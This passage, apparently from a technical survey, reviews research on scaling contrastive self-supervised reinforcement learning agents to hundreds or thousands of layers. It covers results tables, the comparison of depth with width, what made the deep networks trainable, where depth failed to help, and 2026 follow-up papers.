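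*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from depth with a different method, contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent controls a simulated robot that must reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze, with no demonstrations or guiding rewards. The agent's critic turns each pair of state and action into one list of numbers and each goal into another. Training brings the two lists closer together if the agent reached that goal later in the same trajectory, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from a different trajectory. The agent's actor learns to choose actions for which the two lists are close.

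The critic's targets are recorded events, so this method does not bootstrap. The data still change with the policy.

Wang and colleagues increased the depth of the actor and the critic together, from 4 layers to 64. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 |
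| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Performance improved with depth on every task, but the ratios can be misleading. The largest gain was more than a thousandfold, on Humanoid Big Maze, but even the deep agent was near the goal less than 6% of the time. The gain on the plain Humanoid task is more impressive, from about 1% of the time to 65%. The deep agents beat all the other methods tested on eight of the ten tasks.

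Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. The jump came at 8 layers on Ant Big Maze and at 64 on Humanoid U-Maze. A humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with a 16-layer network walked upright. With 256 layers, an agent in the U-Maze learned to vault over the wall. The scoring method may explain part of the abruptness, since an agent that gradually learns to walk scores close to zero until it gets near the goal.

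On Humanoid U-Maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers in the critic. The actor had only 512 layers because its loss exploded early in training with 1,024. Training the deepest networks took about 134 hours, compared with 3 hours for the 4-layer networks.

#### Depth compared with width

These deeper agents were also larger, so Wang and colleagues compared depth with width on three tasks. A network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed one with 4 layers of width 2,048 on all three tasks.

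The number of parameters grows linearly with depth and quadratically with width, since L layers of width h have roughly Lh² weights. The paper states the reverse, which its own example contradicts. Under its rule, a network with 32 layers of width 256 would be eight times as large as one with 4 layers of width 2,048, but the paper gives their sizes as 2 million and 35 million. Four layers of width 2,048 have about 16.8 million weights and eight of width 256 have about 0.5 million, so the deeper network performed better with roughly one thirty-second as many weights. The conclusion that adding depth improves these agents with fewer parameters than adding width still holds.

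#### What made the deep agents trainable

The networks combine residual connections with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, and Swish, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The agents performed much worse without layer normalisation, and they gained much less from depth with ReLU instead of Swish. A few ReLU neurons can closely approximate a Swish neuron on a bounded range, so Swish's advantage is more likely to come from training than from expressivity. A fast simulator supplied at least 100 million steps of experience per task. Larger training batches helped the deeper networks but hardly helped those with 4 layers.

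Deep networks could do better because they fit the data better or because they explore better and so collect more useful data. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once. A collector acted in the environment, and two learners, one deep and one shallow, trained only on the data it gathered. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one on all three tasks, but when the collector was shallow, both learners did badly. Doing well therefore required both good data and a deep network.

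Wang and colleagues attribute the deep learner's advantage on the same data to expressivity. Their experiment does not establish this, because the shallow learner may have been able to represent an equally good policy but failed to find it in training. Ba and Caruana's shallow networks did better when trained to imitate a deep network than when trained directly on the same task, and the same could be true of shallow reinforcement learning agents.

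Two other tests indicate what the deeper networks learned. In a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal, a critic with 4 layers rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance to the goal, while the ratings from a critic with 64 layers followed the shape of the maze. In another test, all the training goals were at most 3 units from the start. Agents with 4 layers then reached only the easiest new goal, 4 units away, while agents with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest, about 6 units away.

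#### Where extra layers did not help

The gains depended heavily on the learning method. Three temporal-difference agents gained nothing from more than 4 layers, or got worse. This is consistent with the problems caused by moving targets, but Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that deep networks train more stably on classification than on predicting a numerical value. The contrastive method both uses classification and avoids bootstrapping, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. Avoiding bootstrapping is not enough by itself, since imitation of recorded behaviour, which also avoids it, did not improve with depth.

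Depth also mostly failed to help contrastive agents that learned from a fixed dataset. When depth increased from 4 to 64 layers, performance fell drastically on two of three tasks and rose slightly on the third. If the gains came mainly from expressivity, they should not depend so much on whether the agent collects its own data.

### Follow-ups in 2026

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard et al., 2026) uses the same architecture with a different objective. Its critic predicts when the agent will reach the goal, again by classifying recorded events. Depth helped here too. On the Humanoid task, the agent reached the goal in below 40% of episodes with 4 layers and 100% with 32.

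At first, however, the humanoid lunged at the target and fell over, so it spent almost no time there, regardless of the network's depth. Adding layers did not fix this, because the objective rewarded the wrong behaviour. After the researchers changed the objective to require 32 consecutive steps at the goal, the agent with 32 layers stayed there for nearly 600 of 1,000 steps.

With 32 layers, the new method clearly beat contrastive agents with up to 64 layers on 7 of 12 tasks. On Arm Push Easy, it came close to the best possible score with 4 layers, while the contrastive method needed 16. In a maze enlarged to four times its original size, the new method succeeded more than 80% of the time and the contrastive agent less than 30%.

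*ANCRe* (2026) repeats the contrastive setup on four tasks with 16 and 64 layers. It concludes that standard residual networks underuse their extra layers, much as late layers in language models often contribute little, and that learning which layers to connect improves the networks.

*Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the work on thousand-layer agents, changes only the actions in contrastive learning. The critic judges a sequence of several actions, and the actor outputs such a sequence. This raised the average success rate across 11 tasks by 93%. A sequence gives the critic more information about where the agent is heading than a single action does. The paper otherwise keeps the benchmark's default network, so the improvement came from how the learning problem was set up, which a theorem about a fixed target function does not address.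 The paper also reports that this improvement compounds with the gains from larger networks.
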